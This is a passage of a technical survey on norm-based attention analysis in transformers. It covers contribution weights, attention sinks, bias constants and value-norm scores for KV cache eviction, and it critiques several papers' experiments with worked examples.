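Value-weighted attention is the product of the attention weight and the value vector's norm. It leaves out the cosine and the division by ‖o‖, which is the same for every token at a given position.

In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have weighted vectors (0.08, 0), (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.20), which sum to (0.38, 0.20). The last column of the table shows what happens if A's transformed vector is (−0.1, 0) instead of (0.1, 0).

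| Token | Share of summed length | Contribution weight | Contribution weight with A reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 0.16 | −0.20 |
| B | 52% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| C | 34% | 0.22 | 0.45 |

C's share falls from 34% to 22% because its vector is at a wider angle to the output than B's. Reversing A leaves the individual vectors' lengths unchanged, so A still has 14% of the summed length, but it now partly cancels B and shortens the output to (0.22, 0.20).

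Contribution weights also have weaknesses. They become very large when vectors nearly cancel. If a head adds (1, 0) and (−0.9, 0), its output is (0.1, 0) and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. A token with a contribution weight of zero can also still affect the output. If the weighted vectors are (0, 1) and (1, −1), the output is (1, 0) and the first token has a contribution weight of zero, but without it the output would point 45 degrees away. The token's norm-based score of 1 is a better guide here because it equals the distance the output would move if the token were removed.

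For a whole layer, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each head's weighted vectors with the layer's output instead of that head's output. The contribution weights then sum to 1 over all heads and tokens combined, so a head that adds little gets a small total share. Kobayashi and colleagues' layer score also accounts for cancellation between heads, but only among vectors from the same token.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between a transformed vector and the layer's output averages about 0.012, and the cosines are spread roughly evenly around zero. Many tokens' vectors therefore point partly against the layer's output, which cannot be detected with any score based on length.

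### How much depends on direction

To compare the three factors, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tried to predict the layer-level contribution weights in Llama 3.1 8B from one or two factors at a time. When they used two, they multiplied them. They then fitted a straight line through zero and calculated R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The figures below are for educational web pages.

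| Factors used | First token | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

For tokens after the first, attention weight alone accounts for less than half of the variation. Adding length raises the share to 0.579, while adding the cosine instead raises it to 0.834. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share is 0.455 for attention weight alone, 0.587 with length and 0.863 with the cosine.

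Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that direction matters more than length. This is right for ordinary tokens, but when the first token is included, length helps more than direction (0.489 compared with 0.305). A prediction that ignores length greatly overestimates the first token's contribution. As in the translation experiment, measuring length seems to help mainly by discounting one heavily attended token.

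These regressions don't show which factor matters to the model's predictions. The contribution weight is by definition the product of all three factors, so using all three would give an R² of exactly 1. A high R² for weight and cosine means that length varies too little among ordinary tokens to change the product much. This agrees with Mudarisov and colleagues, who found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens have similar lengths within each head.

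Contribution weights are also more concentrated than the other two scores. Leaving out the first token, the average entropy in Llama 3.1 8B is 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for value-weighted attention and 2.27 for the absolute size of the contribution weights, equivalent to an even spread over about 14, 13 and 10 tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone infer that direction makes a head more selective. However, multiplying the weights by any factor that varies a lot, even at random, would tend to make them more uneven, so the lower entropy mainly confirms that the cosines vary more than the lengths.

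### Removing high-scoring and low-scoring tokens

A better test is whether the scores predict the effect of intervening on the model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ran such a test on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek 7B. They scored each token in each head by averaging over all positions that can attend to it. Then they set the transformed vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured how much perplexity rose. If a score is faithful, perplexity should rise a lot when the top tokens' vectors are zeroed (comprehensiveness) and only a little when the bottom tokens' vectors are zeroed (sufficiency).

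They compared four scores: the attention weight, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute size of the contribution weight. Attention weights did worst. Multiplying by vector length helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and including direction helped most. The ranking was similar on mathematics problems and web text, except for DeepSeek 7B on web text, where attention weights initially behaved differently when the top tokens were removed.

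At a given position, all heads in a layer share the same output, so dividing by the output's length can't change their relative influence. It only gives more influence to positions with a short output when the scores are averaged. Yet Cunningham and Muça Cirone take the small gain from this division as a sign that each head's influence on the layer matters.

They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks with right and wrong answers, including MMLU (exam questions), Winogrande (deciding what a pronoun refers to) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). Here they removed only low-scoring tokens. With contribution weights, they could remove a larger share before accuracy fell.

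Somewhat surprisingly, value-weighted attention does worse in this comparison, even though it gives exactly the distance the head's output moves when one vector becomes zero. A likely reason is that the tests remove many tokens at once. The parts of their vectors perpendicular to the output point in different directions and partly cancel, while the parts along the output add up. Summing the vectors' lengths therefore overestimates the effect of removing them together, and direction becomes more informative.

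The result also depends on which tokens can be removed. In the main runs, Cunningham and Muça Cirone exempted attention sinks, which they identified by a cosine above 0.95 with the start marker, because they wanted to measure the influence of tokens with meaning. In an appendix, they repeated the test with sinks included. Removing the tokens with the highest attention weights then made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights led to a smoother decline. They count this against attention weights, which they argue wrongly identify sinks as the most critical tokens. But the test treats a ranking as better if removing its top tokens does more damage, so attention weights do better than contribution weights when sinks are included.

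The tests therefore support using contribution weights to rank ordinary tokens, but they do not settle how important a sink is. The difficulty also appears in Qwen3 8B, which has several sinks. These rank near the bottom on most scores, yet removing the lowest-scoring tokens damages the model early.

Setting a token's vector to zero also differs from removing the token from the text. It leaves the attention weights of the other tokens unchanged, so those weights no longer sum to 1. With A's vector set to zero, the output in the example changes from (0.38, 0.20) to (0.30, 0.20), a distance of 0.08. If A were absent and the softmax divided its weight between B and C in proportion to their existing weights, B would get 0.75 and C 0.25, and the output would be (1.5, 1.0), a distance of 1.38. The tests measure how much a model relies on a token's vector in each layer while the token still takes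 its share of the attention.

### A sink that points the other way

Attention sinks have short vectors that also point in unusual directions. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of about −0.1 to −0.2 between the sink's value vector and those of other tokens in all five of their Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. Angles between value vectors are as unreliable as their lengths, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found a cosine of about −0.2 between the transformed vectors of the sink and other tokens, compared with about 0.2 between those of ordinary tokens.

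The pattern extends beyond text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* studies models that process both images and text, in which some image tokens also become sinks.

The 2026 paper reports a median cosine of about −0.1 between the text sink's value vector and the others, but 0.7 to 0.8 between the text sink's and the image sinks'. In models with full attention, the image sinks receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image and contribute vectors 3% to 16% as long as the head's output. Removing these vectors barely changes the output's direction, with a cosine of at least 0.98 between the old and new outputs. Their length explains this almost entirely, since subtracting a vector 16% as long as the output can rotate it by at most about 9 degrees, whatever the vector's direction.

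Direction matters more when the output itself is short. Cunningham and Muça Cirone approximate the length of a head's output as

‖o‖ ≈ √(s²‖f₁‖² + 2s(1 − s)γ + (1 − s)²κ²)

where s is the attention weight on the sink, f₁ is the sink's transformed vector, κ is the length of the other tokens' weighted average, and γ is the dot product of that average with f₁. (Their main text describes κ as the average length of the other vectors, but the derivation requires the length of their average, which is shorter if they don't all point the same way.) If γ is negative, the sink cancels part of what the other tokens add.

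Suppose the ordinary vectors are each 1 unit long and have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. The average of many such vectors is about 0.45 units long. Suppose also that the sink's vector is 0.1 units long and has a cosine of −0.2 with each ordinary vector. The table compares this case with one where the sink's vector is at right angles to the others.

| Attention weight on the sink | Output length, sink opposed | Output length, sink at right angles |
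|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With an opposed sink, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.88, where the sink cancels part of the other tokens' sum. At a weight of 1, the other tokens contribute nothing, so the output is the sink's own vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this in Llama 3.1 8B, where the shortest outputs occur at sink weights well below 1. They present this as a challenge to the view that a head's output gets shorter the more the head attends to the sink.

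However, a minimum below 1 is weak evidence that the sink's vector opposes the others. By their formula, the minimum lies at 1 only if it points sufficiently in the same direction as the others. Even a sink at right angles to them has its minimum at about 0.95 in this example, though the dip is tiny. At a weight of 0.7, the opposed direction shortens the output by about a fifth, but most of the drop from 0.45 comes from moving attention to a short vector.

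The sink's value vector must also be short for the head's output to be negligible when the sink takes nearly all the attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that a head can in principle produce a negligible output through cancellation, but that the other tokens can cancel little once most of the weight is on one token. If one token has all the weight, the output can be zero only if that token's vector is zero. When the weight is shared, the triangle inequality limits how long the sink's vector can be. If the other vectors are 1 unit long and the output is no longer than 0.05 units, the sink's vector can be up to 0.5 units long at a weight of 0.7, but only about 0.11 units at a weight of 0.95.

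Cunningham and Muça Cirone go further and argue that sinks actively suppress information. In their account, many small attention weights on ordinary tokens add up to a drift in the direction those tokens share, and the sink counteracts it. Mudarisov and colleagues similarly describe the sink as a learned subtraction along that direction rather than a pure no-op. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show that short head outputs lie outside the cone that contains 90% of the ordinary vectors, and that setting the sink's vector to zero moves these outputs into it. But an average of vectors inside such a cone also lies inside it, so this would happen in any head whose sink points elsewhere. They also found that perplexity rises steadily as the sink's vector shrinks, which shows that models use the vector but not that they use it to prevent drift.

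*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of changing the direction of each head's output while keeping its length fixed, in models that take several kinds of input. It adds to each output that output's component along the sink's value vector, then rescales the result to the original length. The paper describes this as a rotation towards the sink's direction, but an output with a negative component along that vector rotates further away from it. Performance improved consistently, so two outputs of equal length can affect a model's performance differently.

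The sink's average contribution weight is positive despite its direction, at 0.243 in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.142 in the 8-billion-parameter one, though the second figure comes from the row that may be a copying error. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that contribution weights reduce the first token's importance further than value-weighted attention does, but in the smaller model its importance rises from 0.147 with value-weighted attention to 0.243 with contribution weights.

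The numerical example suggests one reason why an opposed vector can have a positive share. At an attention weight of 0.5, the sink's contribution weight within the head is −0.06, so it slightly shortens the output. At an attention weight of 0.88, its contribution weight is also 0.88, because almost nothing but the sink's vector is left. A large share of a very short output is still a small contribution, so the layer version is safer for comparing heads.

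### Adding a constant to every vector

Neither length nor direction has a fixed meaning if the zero point can move. Suppose one adds the same vector c to all of a head's transformed vectors. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the output becomes

Σⱼ αⱼ(f(xⱼ) + c) = Σⱼ αⱼf(xⱼ) + c

The output shifts by c at every position in every text, whatever the attention weights are. The layer can undo this by subtracting c from the fixed bias it adds at the end. The two versions then compute exactly the same thing, but the norm-based ranking can differ. With c = (0, 1), the example changes as follows:

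| Token | α | f(x) + c | ‖αf(x)‖ before | After adding c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0.1, 1) | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.15 | (2, 1) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.05 | (0, 5) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A moves from last place to first. The constant adds to each token's vector in proportion to that token's attention weight, so a large enough constant makes the norm-based ranking match the ranking by attention weight. Contribution weights have the same problem, changing from 0.16, 0.62 and 0.22 to about 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19.

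BERT has a constant of this kind. Its transformed vector is f(x) = xWⱽWᴼ + bⱽWᴼ, and the second term is the same for every token. *BEFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning models by training only their biases, derives the equivalence between a bias in the value vectors and one added after the output matrix. A software library for studying language models applies it in practice. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* explains, attention weights add up to 1, so value biases have a constant effect, and the library can move them all into a single output bias:

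new bᴼ = bᴼ + Σₕ bⱽₕWᴼₕ

The library's standard processing applies this step by default. Applying it to BERT would leave the predictions unchanged but would change the values of ‖f(x)‖ in any head with a non-zero value bias.

Kobayashi and colleagues' reason for leaving out the output bias applies equally to bⱽWᴼ, which they kept inside f(x). They did not report how the results for [SEP] or frequent words change without this term, so it is unclear how much those results depend on it.

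Removing the bias doesn't fully solve the problem, because transformed vectors can share a component even without a bias. In Gemma, the cosine between the value vectors of ordinary tokens is about 0.4, which suggests a substantial common component. The output of a softmax head equals c + Σα(f(x) − c) for any constant c, and nothing in the attention formula favors c = 0.

### Centring the vectors

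One remedy is to subtract a head's average transformed vector from each of its transformed vectors before measuring their lengths. This removes any constant added to all the vectors, because the average contains the same constant. The result still depends on which texts the average covers, such as the current text alone or a large collection.

Centring could greatly change how important attention sinks appear. In the example with the opposed sink, the sink's vector is a tenth as long as an ordinary one. The sink is 0.5 units from the average of the ordinary vectors, and an ordinary token is about 0.89 units from it, so centring raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.56. Because the sink receives most of the attention, it would then usually rank first.

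The appropriate measurement depends on the question. For the no-op hypothesis, the distance from zero matters, so the measurement has to include any constant that the layer adds. For identifying which tokens change the output, only the differences between transformed vectors matter, so centring is appropriate.

Deleting a token gives a natural choice of centre. If token j disappears and the softmax shares out its weight among the others in proportion, the head's output yᵢ moves by

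αᵢⱼ / (1 − αᵢⱼ) × ‖f(xⱼ) − yᵢ‖

Adding a constant to every transformed vector shifts yᵢ by the same amount, so this distance doesn't change. The distances for A, B and C are 1.38, 0.29 and 0.20. A now ranks first, although its vector is the shortest, because its attention weight leaves less weight for the longer vectors of B and C.

The argument for centring relies on the attention weights summing to 1. In GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, each head has a learned number that adds a term to the softmax's denominator, much like Gu and colleagues' additional key with a zero value vector. gokamoda (2026) shows that this changes the effect of the value bias. If the extra term takes a share of 0.6, the weights on the actual tokens sum to 0.4, and a constant c in their vectors adds only 0.4c to the output. The share varies by position, so no fixed bias can undo the shift. In such a model,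 zero is a meaningful reference point, and subtracting an average would discard part of what the head computes.

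## Removing low-norm tokens, and choosing what to drop from a KV cache

Deleting a token that adds only a short vector to a head's output can change that output by more than the vector's length, because the token's attention weight is redistributed among the other tokens. Setting its value vector to zero leaves the other weights unchanged. Researchers mostly use zeroing to analyse models, while deletion saves memory when a language model discards stored tokens. Several recent methods use the length of value vectors to choose which tokens to discard.

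### Zeroing a value and deleting a token

In the example with tokens A, B and C, setting A's vector to zero shortens the head's output from 0.43 to 0.36, while deleting A lengthens it to 1.80, about four times the original length.

The two results point in the same direction. After a deletion, the softmax divides each remaining weight by what is left of the total, so for a token with attention weight α

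output after deleting = output after zeroing / (1 − α)

The factor is 5 for A, which has a weight of 0.80, and 1.01 for a token with a weight of 0.01. The two operations are therefore nearly equivalent for most tokens in a long text, but they differ greatly for attention sinks. The first token in Llama 3.1 8B has an average weight of 0.71, and deleting a token with that weight makes the remaining output 3.4 times as long. At a weight of 0.95, deletion makes the remaining output 20 times as long.

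If the cache had room for only two of the three tokens, selecting by α‖f(x)‖ would discard A, because that score measures the effect of zeroing a token's contribution. But deleting A changes the output most, even though A adds very little to it, because the attention weight A absorbed goes to the other tokens. Using raw attention weights would discard C, whose deletion changes the output least.

### Removing and shrinking sinks

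The importance of sinks first became clear when they were deleted. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian et al., 2023) studied how models handle long texts when they store only some of the tokens, and found that performance deteriorates if the first tokens are missing. Its method, StreamingLLM, therefore keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones, which stabilises the model.

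This fits the calculation above. Once the sink is gone, many heads that were adding almost nothing each add a lot.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the sink's value vector separately from its attention weight. They multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the layers where that token acts as a sink, and measured perplexity on 128 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. Shrinking a value vector doesn't redistribute attention within its layer, so the vector itself must matter despite its small norm.

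The result could also be explained without Cunningham and Muça Cirone's view that sinks suppress information. The sink's value vector is nearly the same in every text, so it may act much like a constant that the model adds to its representations. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite earlier work that describes sinks as implicit bias terms. The rest of the network adapted to this constant during training, so removing it from 29 layers at once could do harm even if sinks suppress nothing. Deleting the same token from the same texts would show how much of a sink's importance comes from its value vector and how much from its attention weight.

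### The KV cache and accumulated attention

A generative model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. When Llama 2 7B processes eight texts of 32,000 tokens at once, the cache takes up 128 gigabytes, far more than the model's parameters do (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *AhaKV*).

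Eviction methods keep the cache small by permanently deleting the keys and values of some tokens, so later softmax calculations include only the tokens that remain. Eviction is also a practical test of importance scores. If a score identifies the tokens a model needs, the model should still do well without the lowest-scoring tokens.

H2O, a method from 2023 whose name stands for "heavy-hitter oracle", ranks tokens by accumulated attention. The score of token k after t tokens is the sum of the attention weights it has received so far:

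Sₖ = αₖₖ + αₖ₊₁,ₖ + … + αₜₖ

H2O keeps the tokens with the highest scores along with the most recent ones, which have had little time to collect attention.

This sum favours early tokens. Suppose every position in a text of 1,000 tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions. The first token then has a score of 7.5, the 500th has 0.69 and the last has 0.001. Gu and colleagues prove that the expected score always falls with position if all the weights at a given position have the same expected value. In one head of Llama 2, on a text of 3,600 tokens, H2O mostly evicted tokens that came after position 1,500.

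Scissorhands, another method from 2023, counts only the attention from a window of recent positions, so every token before the window has the same number of terms in its sum.

### Multiplying attention by value length

In Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, the accumulated attention is multiplied by the length of the value vector:

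Iₖ = Sₖ ‖vₖ‖₁

The subscript 1 stands for the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For (3, −4) it is 7, while the Euclidean or ℓ2 norm is 5. The method, Value-Aware Token Pruning (VATP), works with the attention sum from either H2O or Scissorhands. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the norms need 1/256 as much memory as the cache itself, and the model generates text at practically the same speed.

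Guo and colleagues found that most heads in layers 3 to 31 of Llama 2 have two attention sinks, whose value vectors have norms close to zero. The new score lowers the rank of these tokens, so VATP could evict them. To prevent this, it always keeps the first 20 tokens in Llama 2 and the first 40 in Vicuna.

They tested VATP on the 16 English tasks of LongBench, a benchmark of long documents that includes question answering, summarisation and code completion. Each model kept half of the cache. VATP did better than H2O on 12 of the 16 tasks in both models, and better than Scissorhands on 13 tasks in Llama 2 and 14 in Vicuna. Averaging the task scores gives the following results:

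| Model | Full cache | H2O | H2O with VATP | Scissorhands | Scissorhands with VATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 32.7 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The gains over H2O are small, at 0.4 points in Llama 2 and 1.1 in Vicuna. But halving the cache with H2O had lowered scores by only 0.9 and 1.4 points, so VATP recovers about half of the loss in Llama 2 and more than three quarters in Vicuna. Some gains on individual tasks are negligible, such as an increase from 21.12 to 21.14 on a summarisation task. In Vicuna, two question-answering tasks account for two thirds of the total gain.

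The comparison also changes two things at once, because VATP both uses value-vector length and protects the first tokens, while H2O and Scissorhands do neither. The beginning of a prompt often contains the instructions, so protecting it could help regardless of vector length. On TriviaQA, one of the question-answering tasks, Llama 2 scored 86.5 with StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first 20 tokens and the most recent ones, compared with 85.4 with H2O and 86.1 with VATP. The protection probably matters less for H2O, whose score already favours early tokens, than for Scissorhands, where VATP's gains are also larger. Protecting the same tokens in every method would separate the effect of protection from the effect of vector length.

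*DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only the score. It removes 60% of the cache with H2O, scoring tokens either by accumulated attention alone or by accumulated attention multiplied by the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of the value vector. The table's first two measures compare a generated summary with a reference, by shared words (ROUGE-1) or by meaning (SBERT).

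| Model and task | Measure | Attention only | With ℓ1 norm | With ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, scientific papers | ROUGE-1 | 26.75 | 26.84 | 26.63 |
| | SBERT | 55.09 | 53.90 | 54.00 |
| Gemma 7B, government reports | ROUGE-1 | 26.76 | 27.03 | 26.75 |
| | SBERT | 62.05 | 61.53 | 61.65 |
| Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | Exact answers (%) | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | Exact answers (%) | 47 | 46 | 46 |
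| Gemma 7B, Qasper | Exact answers (%) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Qasper | Exact answers (%) | 54 | 58 | 58 |

Dehghanighobadi and Fischer describe the gains from the value term as marginal, but about half of the differences are losses. The largest gain, on Qasper, is 4 questions out of 100. Changing how many tokens each layer keeps had a much larger effect, raising the ROUGE-1 score on scientific papers to 29.75 and Gemma's accuracy on Qasper from 6% to 38%.

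Two differences could explain why the value term had less effect here than in VATP. DepthKV's formula doesn't exempt the first tokens. It also combines the attention weights of all heads before multiplying, which makes the connection between a token's weight and its vector's length in a particular head less clear.

Multiplying a token's accumulated attention by the length of its value vector may also be a weak way to use that length. Accumulated attention can differ between tokens by a factor of thousands simply because of their positions. The lengths of ordinary value vectors usually differ much less, so multiplying by them changes few decisions about which tokens to keep.

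The choice of norm seems to matter little. On four question-answering tasks with Llama 2, VATP averaged 28.0 with the ℓ1 norm and 27.7 with either the ℓ2 norm or the largest absolute entry. H2O averaged 27.1 on the same tasks.

AhaKV replaces the accumulated sum with attention from recent positions only, which removes the advantage of early tokens. It also sharpens the softmax as the text gets longer, so that attention doesn't become too evenly spread. Its value term is the squared ℓ2 norm, so a vector twice as long counts four times as much. These squared norms vary sharply from token to token, so choosing by them would break up the text. Gu and colleagues therefore average them over neighbouring tokens and divide by the largest average before multiplying by the attention term.

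Their evidence for the value term is a plot showing that fewer tokens score above a given threshold when the term is included. They conclude that value length helps identify meaningful tokens. But like the lower entropy of contribution weights, the plot shows only that the scores became more concentrated, not that the method keeps better tokens.

*PagedEviction* (Chitty-Venkata, Ye and colleagues, 2025) scores tokens without using attention weights. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never outputs these weights, so an eviction method that needs them has to modify the software or recompute them. PagedEviction divides the ℓ2 norm of a token's value vector by the ℓ2 norm of its key vector. The key norm stands in for attention because earlier research had found that tokens with low key norms tend to receive more of it. The method applies this score to single tokens when the model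 reads the prompt. During generation, it averages the score over pages of 16 tokens and evicts a whole page at a time, which suits how the cache is laid out in memory.

On a news summarisation task with Llama 3.2 3B, PagedEviction reached a ROUGE score of 23.6, which is 1.1 points higher than a baseline that uses only the key norm. This suggests that the value norm helps, although evicting whole pages instead of single tokens may also have affected the result.

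### Keeping the longest value vectors

Eviction methods can also keep a token because of its vector length, even if it currently receives little attention. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, tested this on Qwen3 models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the prompt averages 198 tokens and the 4-billion-parameter model's output averages 17,790, so most of the cache comes from text the model wrote itself.

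A small share of the value vectors in this model are unusually long. Chang and colleagues measure them by their range, the largest entry minus the smallest. They first evicted the tokens whose value vectors had the largest ranges while the model solved school mathematics problems with a cache of 512 tokens. Accuracy fell to 14.3%, compared with about 53% when they evicted tokens at random. The model often got stuck rechecking its own work. In one case, it reached the correct answer but kept questioning it and never finished.

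They then did the reverse and reserved part of the cache for tokens with large ranges. They filled the rest with the tokens that had the highest recent attention, as the existing method SnapKV does.

| How the model fills its 512-token cache | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| By recent attention only | 64.3% |
| 16 places reserved for the largest ranges | 73.3% |
| 256 places reserved for the largest ranges | 80.5% |
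| 16, 32 or 64 places reserved for random tokens | 63.4–65.6% |
| Full cache, no eviction | 88.4% |

This is stronger evidence for value length than the comparisons with H2O, because the attention score and cache size stay the same. The test that reserves places for random tokens also rules out the possibility that reserving just any tokens would help. Using the ℓ2 norm instead of the range made almost no difference (84.6% and 84.5% in a version that also adds randomness to the selection).

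Unlike value-weighted attention, the method keeps a token with a very long vector even if its attention weight is close to zero. This makes sense for eviction, because nobody knows which tokens the model will attend to later, and losing a long vector does more damage if the model does attend to it. Reserving places for long vectors also avoids VATP's problem with sinks, which have short vectors but receive so much attention that they are likely to qualify for the other places.

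The complete method, VASE, fills those other places by random sampling, with higher chances for tokens that receive more attention. Sampling gives every token some chance of being kept, so the cache stays more varied. On the same mathematics problems, sampling alone raised accuracy from 64.3% to 70.9%.

VASE averaged 59.1% on five harder sets of mathematics and science questions, with the 4-billion-parameter model and about a quarter of the cache. SnapKV averaged 49.2%, and R-KV, the best earlier eviction method in the comparison, averaged 54.7%. These results combine the effects of value length and randomness. In Chang and colleagues' own results, R-KV does better than VASE on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with both the 4-billion and the 14-billion-parameter model. This contradicts their statement that VASE beats every baseline in every combination of task and model.

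### How much length can do without attention

A score that ignores attention almost completely can also work surprisingly well. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, combine value length with PageRank, the method Google originally used to rank web pages. PageRank imagines someone following links at random and ranks a page by how often this person arrives there. Kim and Park replace the links with attention weights, so a token ranks highly if other highly ranked tokens attend to it. The eviction score is

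sᵢ = (πᵢ + ε) ‖vᵢ‖₂

where πᵢ is the token's PageRank and ε is a small constant. As in VATP, sinks are an exception, and the method always keeps them.

PRKV calculates PageRank for the most recent tokens and a sample of earlier ones, while a second version, PRKV-GLB, calculates it for all tokens. To see what each part of the score contributes, Kim and Park removed the value norm in one test and PageRank in another. The table gives Qwen3 8B's average LongBench score, which is 47.3 with the full cache, and includes SnapKV for comparison.

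| Score | 10% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRKV | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 37.6 |
| PRKV without value norm | 46.1 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 32.9 |
| PRKV-GLB | 47.5 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 45.8 | 39.1 |
| PRKV-GLB without value norm | 47.1 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Value norm only | 48.7 | 48.8 | 48.5 | 44.7 | 35.2 |
| SnapKV | 47.1 | 46.7 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 35.1 |

The value norm helps at every level of compression. With half the cache removed, it adds 7.7 points to PRKV's score and 3.8 to PRKV-GLB's. Used alone, it does about as well as the complete methods with up to half of the cache removed, and clearly better than SnapKV at 50% and 75% compression. PageRank helps mainly at high compression. Without the value norm, PRKV-GLB performs almost the same as SnapKV, which averages recent attention weights.

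The constant ε helps explain these results. Kim and Park add it for numerical stability and set it to 0.001 for this model and benchmark. But PageRank values add up to 1, so in a text of 8,000 tokens the average value in PRKV-GLB is 0.000125, an eighth of ε. For a typical token, the term in brackets is therefore almost constant, and the score depends mainly on vector length.

The effect is probably even greater in PRKV. Its graph for a text of this length contains only about 190 tokens, and the others appear to have a PageRank of zero. To keep 4,000 tokens, PRKV must then choose nearly all of them by value norm. Without the norm, it would have no way to rank them, which would explain why it loses so much more than PRKV-GLB. The 7.7 points are therefore an overestimate of what the value norm adds to a working attention score, and the comparison with PRKV-GLB is fairer.

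Several scores in the table are also higher than the full cache's 47.3, so removing tokens can evidently help a model on this benchmark, perhaps by taking away distractions. A better score after eviction therefore doesn't always mean that a method preserved more of what the full model relied on.

Using the value norm made little difference in DepthKV's experiments but a large difference in the experiments on Qwen3. The models and tasks differ, so the cause is uncertain. But the large gains come from methods in which the norm directly determines whether many tokens are kept, either because some places are reserved for tokens chosen by norm or because the other factor in the score is nearly constant. In DepthKV, the norm can only adjust a sum that already varies enormously.

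### Measuring length before the output matrix

All of these methods measure the stored value vector v, not the transformed vector f(x). Kim and Park start their derivation from the length after the output matrix is applied, then drop the matrix as an approximation. As with BERT, the ranking of tokens can therefore depend on how a model splits its calculation between the value and output matrices.

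The ℓ1 norm and the range have a further weakness, which is that even a rotation changes them. Rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 1.41). The ℓ2 norm is still 2, but the ℓ1 norm rises from 2 to 2.83 and the range falls from 2 to 0. If the output matrix reverses the rotation, the model's output stays the same. This seems to matter less in practice than the example suggests, since Chang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between range and ℓ2 norm in Qwen3 4B.

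Using ‖f(x)‖ instead is harder in newer models with grouped-query attention, where each head in a group transforms the same stored value vector differently, giving vectors with different norms. Evicting a token removes it from every head in the group, although it may be a sink in one head and an ordinary token in another. An eviction score therefore has to combine the effects on all the heads, including the attention that each would have to redistribute.

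## From one head to the whole network

The score α‖f(x)‖ measures a token's contribution only up to the output of the attention step. In BERT, the residual connection then adds the token's own incoming vector, and layer normalisation rescales the sum. A feed-forward network transforms the result, followed by a second residual connection and normalisation. The next layer then mixes vectors that already combine information from several tokens. A token can therefore dominate one head but hardly affect the prediction. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups extended norm-based analysis to these steps one at a time.

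### The residual connection and layer normalisation

The residual connection is already a sum, so it needs no special treatment. Layer normalisation computes

LN(y) = (y − m(y)) / s(y) ⊙ γ + β

where m(y) is the mean of y's entries, s(y) is their standard deviation, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In their 2021 follow-up, Kobayashi and colleagues use the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If y is a sum of vectors yⱼ, one for each token, then

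LN(y) = Σⱼ g(yⱼ) + β, where g(yⱼ) = (yⱼ − m(yⱼ)) / s(y) ⊙ γ

The decomposition is exact because the same standard deviation, s(y), divides every term, even though s(y) is not linear. It describes the existing sum but doesn't predict what would happen without a token, because removing one term would change s(y) and therefore all the other terms.

The output at position i now has two parts (leaving out β):

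context = Σⱼ≠ᵢ g(Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ))

own = g(Σₕ αʰᵢᵢ fʰ(xᵢ) + xᵢ)

The context-mixing ratio is ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖own‖). Its average depends heavily on which steps the calculation includes:

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
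| Vector lengths and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

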